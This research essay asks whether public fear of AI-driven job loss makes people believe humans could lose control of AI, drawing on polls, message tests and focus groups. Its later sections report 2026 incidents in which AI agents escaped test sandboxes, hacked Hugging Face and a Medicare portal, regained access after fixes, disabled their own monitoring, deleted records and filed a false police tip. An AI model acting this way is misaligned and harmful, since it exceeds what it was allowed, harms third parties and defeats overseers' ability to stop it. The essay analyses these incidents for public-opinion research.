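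Answering habits can also make separate fears look linked. Gruetzemacher and colleagues used sliders that started at zero, and someone who drags every slider far to the right will seem to link all 18 risks. Palm and colleagues used the same seven-point scale for all eight worries, which could cause the same problem. Researchers can reduce it by comparing each rating with that person's average. The Saudi scale is better protected because 7 of its 13 statements are reversed. A person who said yes to everything would score only 6, so a habit of agreeing can't explain the average of 9.35, though a generally anxious temperament could.

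Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, faces a similar difficulty in a survey of 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. Workers who thought AI was more likely to automate their jobs would accept a smaller guaranteed income to give up work. Jacobs warns that pessimistic people might both accept less money and expect their jobs to be automated. The analysis adjusted for income, occupation, country and many other factors, but could not adjust for every difference between pessimistic and optimistic workers.

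### What repeated interviews would add

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by interviewing the same people several times. Suppose they ask about both fears in January, May and September. They can check whether people whose job fear rose between January and May then had a larger rise in belief in loss of control by September than other people did. A lifelong pessimist would not distort the result much, because the researchers compare each person with their own earlier answers. They could also check whether belief in loss of control rises first.

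The Annenberg surveys show that surveying the same people again is practical. Of the spring respondents, 93 per cent answered again in the summer. Opposition to local data centres rose by about 12 points between the two surveys. Measuring that change among the same 1,241 people gave a range of uncertainty roughly a quarter narrower than treating the two full samples as unrelated.

Small effects would still be hard to detect. If one person in ten became newly afraid of losing their job between interviews, a panel of that size would contain about 124 of them. A percentage based on so few people has a margin of error of about 9 points, and the climate messages that Voelkel and colleagues tested had much smaller effects. A panel would need several thousand people, or have to concentrate on occupations such as translation, where many workers might become afraid at once.

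If a company unexpectedly replaced some of its staff with AI, researchers could compare its workers with those at a similar company that did not, provided they had interviewed both groups beforehand. Both groups would see the same national news, so news coverage would be less likely to explain a difference in their later beliefs. But the workers who saw the layoffs would also have learned what AI can do and how far to trust their employer. To find out whether fear itself changed their minds, researchers would need to measure their fear, their view of what AI can do, and their trust in their employer.

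## Whether starting from jobs makes loss of control more believable

A survey can show that the same people fear both job loss and loss of control of AI, but a campaigner wants to know whether talking about the first will make people fear the second. Since 2024, several research groups have tested messages about AI on members of the public. One of them, the American opinion research firm Engagious, tried to use people's present worries to make catastrophe believable.

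### Focus groups that heard about jobs first

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups, in late July and mid-August 2026, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, people turn a dial up or down as they listen to a script to show which lines they like. The researchers expected that starting a script with people's current worries about AI would earn credibility they could use to introduce catastrophic risks and then the case for regulation.

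The first round disappointed them. The script raised present problems, then argued that people should take catastrophe seriously because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

Between the rounds, details came out about an incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked others. Engagious replaced the three executives with a simple account of it. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. According to Engagious, the change had a "sizable persuasive effect", and people stopped treating the future dangers as scaremongering.

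Both rounds raised present harms before catastrophe, but the first round failed, which suggests that this order was not enough to make catastrophe plausible. The researchers admit they did not foresee needing a real example.

Talking about jobs may still have helped. Every group that heard about the incident also heard about present harms, so we can't tell whether the incident would have been just as persuasive by itself. Someone who has just agreed that AI threatens jobs and children may listen more patiently to a story about an escaped model.

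The incident may not fully explain the second script's higher score either. The first script said that AI was making people dumber, which participants doubted because they didn't think it had happened to them. The second said that AI was dehumanising, which scored much better. It also acknowledged that the danger sounds like science fiction, and participants responded by mentioning films such as *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Admitting that a claim sounds far-fetched can make a speaker seem more honest, which might also have helped.

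Engagious did not assign people to the two scripts at random, and it doesn't say how many took part or how far they turned their dials. The script also raised other current problems, including data centres, privacy and harm to children, so even a complete success would not have shown that fear of unemployment persuaded people. The researchers hoped to make the message as a whole more credible, and someone who agrees with a speaker about data centres may trust that speaker about catastrophe without fearing for their own job.

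### How to separate jobs from the incident

Researchers could separate the two effects by writing four versions of the script and randomly assigning people to them. The table shows invented results for the share of each group who believe afterwards that people could lose control of AI.

| | Script without the incident | Script with the incident |
|---|---|---|
| Without jobs | 20% | 30% |
| Starting with jobs | 22% | 38% |

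In this example, jobs alone add 2 points and the incident alone adds 10. Together they add 18, which is 6 more than the sum of the separate effects:

(38 − 22) − (30 − 20) = 6

Starting with jobs would then help mainly by making people more receptive to the incident, much as Engagious hoped. If the last figure were 30 per cent instead of 38, starting with jobs would add nothing once people had heard about the incident. Engagious tested only scripts like those in the bottom row, so its results fit both possibilities.

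With 1,000 people in each of the four groups, the extra 6 points would have a margin of error of about 5.5 points, so even 4,000 participants would barely be enough to detect that difference.

### Headlines about catastrophe

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) randomly assigned people in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, but they tested the reverse effect, whether warnings of extinction distract the public from harms AI is already causing.

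They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Participants read five headlines, each with a few introductory lines, about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. A control group read none. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, or how much they would matter.

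The table shows how headlines about existential risk changed people's ratings. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, three or four would probably look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect, so the last column uses their adjusted results.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change in points | Significant after adjustment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
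| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | No |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | Narrowly not |
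| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

The only result that suggests distraction is the fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment, and it did not recur in the larger third one. There is therefore little evidence that talk of extinction makes individuals care less about lost jobs or biased decisions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that such talk might still affect funding or regulators' attention, which experiments on individuals can't measure.

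The first two rows matter more for campaigners who want people to believe in loss of control. Warnings of catastrophe raised how capable people thought AI was of causing one by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Thinking AI capable of a catastrophe is close to believing in one, but a person can think AI capable of a disaster that they don't expect to happen. The change was small, but it came from reading just five headlines and didn't require anyone to worry about jobs first.

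The first experiment also offers weak evidence that fear of one danger can spread to another. Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harm by 0.18 points, almost two-thirds as much as they raised ratings for existential harm. The third experiment found a smaller rise that could be due to chance. Even if the effect is real, belief may spread less easily from immediate harms to existential ones. A machine that could end humanity could presumably do a clerk's job, but one that does a clerk's job may be nowhere near that capable.

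The experiments could also help show whether belief can pass in the other direction, from a present harm to a catastrophe. One group read only about immediate dangers, and Hoes and Gilardi also asked participants about existential ones. If this group rated existential dangers higher than the control group did, that would be evidence that it can. Hoes and Gilardi give no figure for this comparison in their article, but their data are public, so anyone could calculate it. The result still wouldn't isolate the effect of reading about job loss, because this group read about threats such as discrimination and misinformation, according to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*.

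They also used factor analysis, which finds answers that vary together. Answers about existential risks formed one group and answers about immediate risks another, so people don't seem to treat all the dangers of AI as one. But separate groups can still be correlated, so this doesn't rule out some spread between them.

### Which harms make people act

Jobs ranked well above extinction in two other tests. In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans to compare 18 messages on six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. They wanted to find which messages would make people most likely to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting a politician. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages.

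Of the six themes, jobs scored highest and existential risk lowest, while the theme of children also scored well. Existential risk was the lowest or second-lowest theme for most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

This method gives a reliable order but says little about how much any message would achieve. A simple way to score a message is:

(times picked as most compelling − times picked as least compelling) ÷ times shown

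Respondents pick one "most" and one "least" in every question, so the scores average zero if each message appears equally often. If all 18 messages became twice as moving, the scores would stay the same. Existential risk could therefore come last even if its messages moved many people, as long as the others moved them more.

A low score also doesn't mean people disbelieved the message. Someone who is sure that AI could escape human control might still pick the message about jobs, because a petition seems more likely to protect his wages than to save humanity. Someone else might pick it because he thinks talk of extinction is nonsense.

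In March 2026 Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, reported a randomised trial in which 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI. On its index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58 and human extinction 14, the lowest. By the end of the trial, more than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

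Jobs came first in the American test but well behind the environment in the British one. The results are compatible, since the American test, by Trippenbach and colleagues, had no environmental theme. Data centres that use a lot of water and electricity give people something local to oppose, while a worker who fears being replaced may not know whom to complain to. In the American focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected their own risk of losing one to politics. Many thought it was up to them to retrain.

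Social Change Lab found that anger was the only emotion that predicted action. A bookkeeper who is afraid of losing her job may therefore do less than one who is angry with her employer. But anger with an employer doesn't necessarily make people more likely to believe that AI could escape human control.

Both tests were designed to compare how well different harms move people to act, not to find out whether belief in one danger spreads to another. In a funding proposal on Manifund, a website where donors choose projects to support, Social Change Lab planned to tell different people about different harms and measure both their intentions and their actions. Researchers using that design could easily also ask everyone how likely people are to lose control of AI. If those who had read about jobs gave higher estimates than a control group that had read nothing, fear of job loss would be a plausible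 reason.

The groups that Trippenbach and colleagues considered easiest to mobilise also suggest that the people who fear for their jobs can be different from those who fear catastrophe. One group, the Tech-Positive Urbanites, use AI a lot and are twice as likely as the average respondent to think it could soon do almost everything in their job. In focus groups they described AI as part of a wider loss of control, but the remarks quoted from them are about capitalism and rich "tech bros" rather than machines that don't follow instructions. Another group, the World Guardians, felt their own jobs were safer but were almost twice as likely as average to worry about AI as a risk to future generations and society.

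### Whether a message can make people fear for their jobs

A campaign that starts from jobs could rely on the fear people already have or try to frighten more people. An experiment by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang suggests that frightening more people is difficult. They surveyed 2,440 American adults in March 2024, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). Three groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses, with a different date for each group (2026, 2030 or 2060). A control group got no date.

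Menon and Zhang expected nearer dates to cause more alarm, because people tend to treat distant events as abstract. Worry about unemployment rose modestly across the three dates combined, but only the 2060 forecast had a statistically significant effect on its own. The forecasts barely changed people's views on retraining, a universal basic income or other policies.

The experiment does not show that a distant date frightens people more than a near one, because an effect can be significant for 2060 and not for 2026 even when the difference between the two is small enough to be chance. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found the 2060 forecast more believable. A reader who thinks a forecast is absurd has no reason to fear it, however soon it is supposed to happen. But the experiment did not measure how believable people found each forecast, so this explanation is a guess.

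UC Merced quotes the researchers as calling beliefs about automation "stubborn". One short text may not change these beliefs much, but they do change over years. The Pew surveys found that more Americans expected job losses in 2026 than in 2024. The experiment is from early 2024, so the same text might have a larger effect now.

Menon and Zhang asked about jobs, not loss of control, but their result shows why transfer would be hard to detect. A message about jobs can affect belief in loss of control through fear only to the extent that it makes people more afraid for their jobs:

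change in belief = change in job fear × effect of job fear on belief

Suppose a message makes an extra 5 per cent of readers fear for their jobs, and this makes each of them 20 percentage points more likely to believe in loss of control. Belief among all readers would rise by only 1 percentage point (0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01). If about 30 per cent of people already believed in loss of control, researchers would need roughly 33,000 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change. A message test of ordinary size could easily miss it, even if job fear strongly affected the few people the message made afraid.

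Actual layoffs would probably frighten people much more than reading a paragraph about the year 2030, so they may change people's beliefs in ways that message tests can't reproduce.

### The dispute over leading with everyday harms

Trippenbach and colleagues advise starting from near harms partly because they see three psychological barriers to warnings of extinction. People avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. Trippenbach and colleagues took these barriers from research on other subjects and acknowledge that they have no direct experiments on AI.

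They also discuss a counterexample, *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war that influenced public opinion. They answer that nuclear war was not remote from experience, because people had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered bombed cities from the Second World War. If they are right, a catastrophe can seem real without resembling a problem in someone's own life, as long as something like it has already happened. That fits the second round of the Engagious focus groups, and it gives campaigners a reason to look for real examples of AI escaping control as well as of lost jobs.

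The rest of their case is political. Groups with different complaints about AI together give politicians a reason to act, and politicians may then pass laws that do more than address those complaints. In their example, public anger about the suicides of young people who had relied on chatbots could lead to compulsory safety tests, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, all of which would also help against misaligned AI.

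Other writers on AI activism also favour starting with everyday concerns. In the AI Now Institute's *Facing a changing industry, AI activists rethink their strategy*, co-director Amba Kak says AI must be seen to affect "people's material lives". She argues that government policy won't change unless people build power from below, so an appeal to everyday life can make sense to campaigners whatever they think about extinction. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* offers climate change as a model because activists made it more tangible by linking it to traffic pollution. But experiments on climate messages have not shown that fear of dirty air makes people believe in warming, so the climate example is better evidence that everyday harms can help build a coalition than that they can change beliefs.

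Local complaints may not combine into a larger cause. Social Change Lab, writing in Waging Nonviolence (2025), described protests against particular uses of AI as scattered and local, and said they had not yet grown into a movement about AI's wider risks. Trippenbach and colleagues also accept that this won't happen automatically. They worry that governments might stop at age limits for chatbots or other symbolic measures that calm the public without making AI much safer.

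Jobs are an awkward starting point for this strategy. Safety testing is an obvious response to a chatbot that encourages suicide, because the product has done something it shouldn't, but an AI that replaces a translator has done what its buyer wanted. The usual remedies for job loss, such as retraining and income support, don't involve testing models for unintended aims. So although jobs scored best in the American message test, concern about them may lead less directly to laws that would reduce the risk of losing control of AI.

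Leicht makes a broader objection in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, warning that safety advocates can't control a popular movement once they build it. A movement that grew out of anger about layoffs would have its own leaders and demands, and those leaders might accept a deal that protected workers but left AI laboratories alone. Trippenbach and colleagues agree that nobody should build a popular movement focused narrowly on AI safety. But they conclude that campaigners should build a broader one, which would make it even harder for safety advocates to keep their own concerns at the centre.

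Another objection is that leading with jobs wins support from people who still don't believe in the larger danger. The first Engagious round is some evidence for this, because participants backed six policies whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. They included government tests of AI systems, compulsory reporting of incidents and a "kill switch" that would let companies turn AI off in a crisis.

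The lack of belief may not matter much for these policies. A kill switch sounds like an easy precaution, and people can want one without expecting to need it, just as shoppers in the 1970s could give up spray cans without being sure that the ozone layer was in danger. Conservatives in the focus groups distrusted regulation in general but were more open to specific measures like these. Nobody in the groups had to give anything up for them, though, and support might fall if people learned that a rule would delay a new medicine or put their country behind China.

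Belief in loss of control matters more when people have to choose between policies that protect jobs and policies that keep AI under control. Once a law protected a worker's job, she would probably object to laboratories training more capable systems only if she had some reason to think those systems might escape human control.

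## AI agents that disobey as a felt harm

Seeing an AI agent ignore its instructions gives a worker a more direct reason to think that AI could escape human control than being laid off does. If any AI harm is related to loss of control as skin cancer was to ozone collapse, it is probably this one. Here, an agent disobeys when it acts against the instructions of its user or developer, whatever the reason. To match skin cancer, disobedience would have to share a mechanism with loss of control, and ordinary people would have to expect it to harm them. The incidents of 2026 made it much easier to argue that the mechanism is shared than that ordinary people expect to be harmed.

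### Who the 2026 incidents harmed

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test got out of the environment meant to isolate them. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they broke into some of the company's research systems and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test there. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with public models. Hugging Face was still checking whether customers' data had been affected when it published the disclosure.

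The main harm was therefore to a business and its staff. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*) and reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*).

A month earlier, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending had broken into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved some non-public data, but Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records or personal information. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, still condemned the breach in those terms and described it in a speech to the United Nations.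 The government set up a taskforce, and the breach strengthened its case for an AI safety law in 2027. Politicians can evidently act on such an incident even if no voter has felt harmed by it.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes four kinds of unintended action by Claude models, some of them on US government websites. Anthropic says the cases had "minimal real-world impact". In one, Claude submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the tip was marked as spam and never reached the police. The police mentioned "grieving families" in their statement. If a detective had followed up the tip, it might have given one of those families false hope.

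Individuals came closer to harm in an incident Anthropic had disclosed earlier. During a security test, Claude mistook a real company for a fictional one with a similar name, downloaded the company's user data in bulk and deleted records. Anthropic says it notified all the affected parties, but a person whose details were in the download might not know that an AI agent had taken them.

### How much of the mechanism is the same

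Job losses are evidence mainly of what AI can do. The 2026 incidents are relevant to all three conditions that Bengio and colleagues give for loss of control (capability, tendency and opportunity), but they match only the early steps of the catastrophe.

| Step towards loss of control | Did it happen in these incidents? |
|---|---|
| AI acts in ways that its developers or users did not intend | Yes |
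| Oversight fails to stop it in time | Yes |
| AI regains access after people block it | Yes, in the July breach |
| AI resists correction or shutdown | Not clearly |
| AI gains lasting power that people can't take back | No |
| The harm reaches a whole society | No |

Oversight failed for weeks. An OpenAI team saw warning signs in late May, but OpenAI discovered what its own models were doing only after an alert, three days after Hugging Face had disclosed the July intrusion. OpenAI took nearly 12 weeks to tell the Australian agency responsible for Medicare about the June breach, and the Philadelphia police waited about as long to hear about the false tip.

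The third step is harder to interpret. Early in July, OpenAI repaired a system that its agents had been misusing, and the agents almost immediately found another way to the internet. The engineers had corrected the system, not the agents' behaviour, so the agents were not necessarily resisting correction, although it looks that way. Once the company understood the breach, it stopped the tests and quarantined the model mainly responsible. Nolan (2026) points out in *OpenAI’s models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face* that OpenAI could still identify that model and control its access. A model that nobody could find or switch off would be a different and harder problem.

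The comparison with UV-B is weakest here. A larger dose of UV-B does more of the same damage to living cells, but a million false tips sent to the police by AI systems would not amount to loss of control unless people also lost the ability to stop those systems.

One could plausibly lead to the other, however. Fortune reports that Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour in its October report to "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't complete a task, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. If the restriction were an order to shut down, the same habit would mean resisting correction. A system could therefore become hard to stop just by trying to finish its work, without any secret ambition. Persistence explains less well why a system would hold lasting power, since an agent that is only trying to finish a task has no obvious reason to keep its access afterwards.

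Disobedience is also better evidence of the larger danger than skin cancer was. An agent that ignores its instructions is itself a small example of AI acting against people's intentions, whereas a tumour gave nobody a reason to think that CFCs were destroying ozone.

### Misalignment or poor security

Some observers think these incidents reveal more about careless testing than about AI. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* takes this view of the earlier Claude incidents. The testers told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error connected it to the real internet. In The Next Web's account, Claude believed the testers. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor, told Nolan that even in the Hugging Face breach the models were pursuing the goal OpenAI had set them, only in an unexpected way.

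OpenAI had also reduced the models' safeguards for the test. When it later added the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT, their tendency to break into other systems fell, in the largest drop by a factor of more than 100.

Fuller investigations have made the careless-testing explanation less convincing. Anthropic first described its incidents as closer to operational failures, then decided that it had relied too much on Claude's stated beliefs. It re-ran the most worrying case with clearer signs that the targets were real. The model's behaviour hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to two forms of misalignment: a bias towards interpreting evidence in whatever way justified continuing, and recklessness in pursuit of the task.

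OpenAI reached a similar conclusion about the July breach. Many of its agents continued the break-in for days after they had the answers they needed, and some abandoned their tasks to gain access that might help other agents. Other agents recognised that the activity was wrong and refused to take part. OpenAI published these findings a month after Ó hÉigeartaigh's comment, and they are hard to reconcile with the idea that the models never strayed from their assignment.

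Even so, Anthropic found no model in its incidents pursuing goals beyond the assigned task or trying to evade oversight. It is also unclear whether the problem is getting worse. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio told Nolan that recent models show far higher rates of misalignment than earlier ones. But in Anthropic's simulation of its worst incident, two newer models took severely harmful actions about 30 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 80 per cent for the model originally involved.

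OpenAI's uncertainty is clearest in two October cases where its agents weakened its safety monitoring during routine work. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), the company suggested this might be "benign" over-persistence but said it had no "satisfying explanation".

Poor security and misalignment are compatible explanations. If a farmer leaves a gate open, that explains how the bull got into the lane, but not why it charged a cyclist. Poor security does make an AI system's behaviour weaker evidence about how such systems behave when they are well secured, and an example with invented numbers can illustrate how much weaker. Let M be the claim that AI systems have a lasting tendency to work around restrictions, and suppose a newspaper reader thinks M is 30 per cent likely.

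| Where the agent disobeys | Chance of this if M is true | Chance of this if M is false | Reader's belief in M afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a test with safeguards reduced | 90% | 60% | 39% |
| In a finished product with safeguards on | 50% | 10% | 68% |

With these numbers, minor disobedience by an ordinary AI shopping assistant should change her mind more than a spectacular breach in a laboratory test.

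### When the agent has your bank details

AI companies now sell agents that send email and spend money for their users, so an agent that disobeys could harm its user personally. For now, warnings about such losses are much easier to find than well-documented victims. Lichtenberg (2026), in *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?*, asks readers to imagine an agent that is told to convert $10,000 into Canadian dollars but makes an unauthorised bet with it. Experts interviewed by CBS News advised against letting agents shop, partly because criminals could trick them into giving away card details.

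American law could make these losses painful. *The Next AI Frontier* (2025), by the US law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, explains that customers who notify their bank properly usually lose no more than $50 from unauthorised credit card payments, or up to $500 from other electronic payments. But an agent's overspending may not count as unauthorised. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), by the law firm Goodwin, explains that the law presumes a customer who gives an agent her bank credentials has authorised its transfers, even those she did not intend.

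Suppose a woman tells her agent to spend up to $200 on a coat, and it spends $900 from her bank account. If a thief had taken the money, she would probably get at least $400 back. Because she gave the agent her login, the bank might refund nothing, leaving her to hope that the shop accepts returns.

Companies have a reason to protect customers from losses caused by disobedient AI agents, since customers who lose money will stop using agents. In April, American Express announced that it would cover mistaken purchases by AI agents registered with it, according to Fortune (2026). The more widely companies offer such protection, the less disobedience will resemble skin cancer as a personal harm, because someone who gets her money back has suffered little more than inconvenience.

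Many of the losses will also have causes other than disobedience. An agent that books a flight for the wrong Friday has made a mistake, and one that sends card details to a fake shop has been tricked. Only an agent that buys the ticket after its user told it not to has disobeyed. All three could look the same on a bank statement. Mistakes might even make loss of control seem less believable, because a man whose agent books him a hotel in Birmingham, Alabama, instead of Birmingham, England, may decide that AI is too stupid to escape human control.

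There is no good evidence yet that being harmed by a disobedient agent makes people believe that humans could lose control of AI. A real incident seemed to persuade Engagious's focus groups, but the participants had only heard about it. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reports a poll in which the share of Americans who thought AI was harming society rose from 36 to 39 per cent in the month to September. That rise could be due to chance, and it concerns belief in harm to society rather than in loss of control. Researchers writing on Anthropic's alignment blog use concrete agent failures as "anchor points" for abstract threats, but they do so to help developers measure those failures, not to persuade the public.

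Pollsters could ask people whether an AI agent had ever done something they had told it not to do, and whether they thought humanity could lose control of AI. Simply comparing the two answers might mislead, because the people whose agents disobey most often will be those who use agents most, and they probably liked AI to begin with. Interviewing people before they first get an agent and again a year later would avoid much of this problem.

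### Job loss and disobedience compared

Skin cancer was intensely personal and closely connected to the damage a thinner ozone layer would do. No AI harm yet has both qualities to the same degree.

| Harm | How personally people feel it | What it shares with the larger danger |
|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer | Very strongly | UV-B damage to living cells |
| Job loss to AI | Strongly, through lost pay | Capable, autonomous AI, but not disobedience |
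| An agent breaks into an organisation | Hardly at all, for most people | Unintended action and failed oversight |
| A personal agent disobeys its user | Usually mildly, though it could be costly | Unintended action and sometimes failed oversight |

Job loss does share more with passive loss of control, but disobedience is the closer match for the active form.

Whether disobedient agents or layoffs would do more to make active loss of control believable depends on how belief spreads. If 3* is right, disobedient agents are much more likely to persuade people. If people mostly reason from a general dislike of AI, losing a salary may influence them more than having an agent choose the wrong coat, even though the lost salary is weaker evidence.

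A more serious act of disobedience could both harm someone personally and show her what losing control of AI is like. Suppose a personal agent sends a woman's medical records to everyone in her address book and keeps sending them after she tells it to stop. No refund would repair the harm, and for a few minutes she would have been unable to control an AI system. She might then find it easier to imagine an AI system disobeying the operators of a power grid. But if she stopped the agent by closing her account, she might just as easily conclude that people will always be able to switch AI off.
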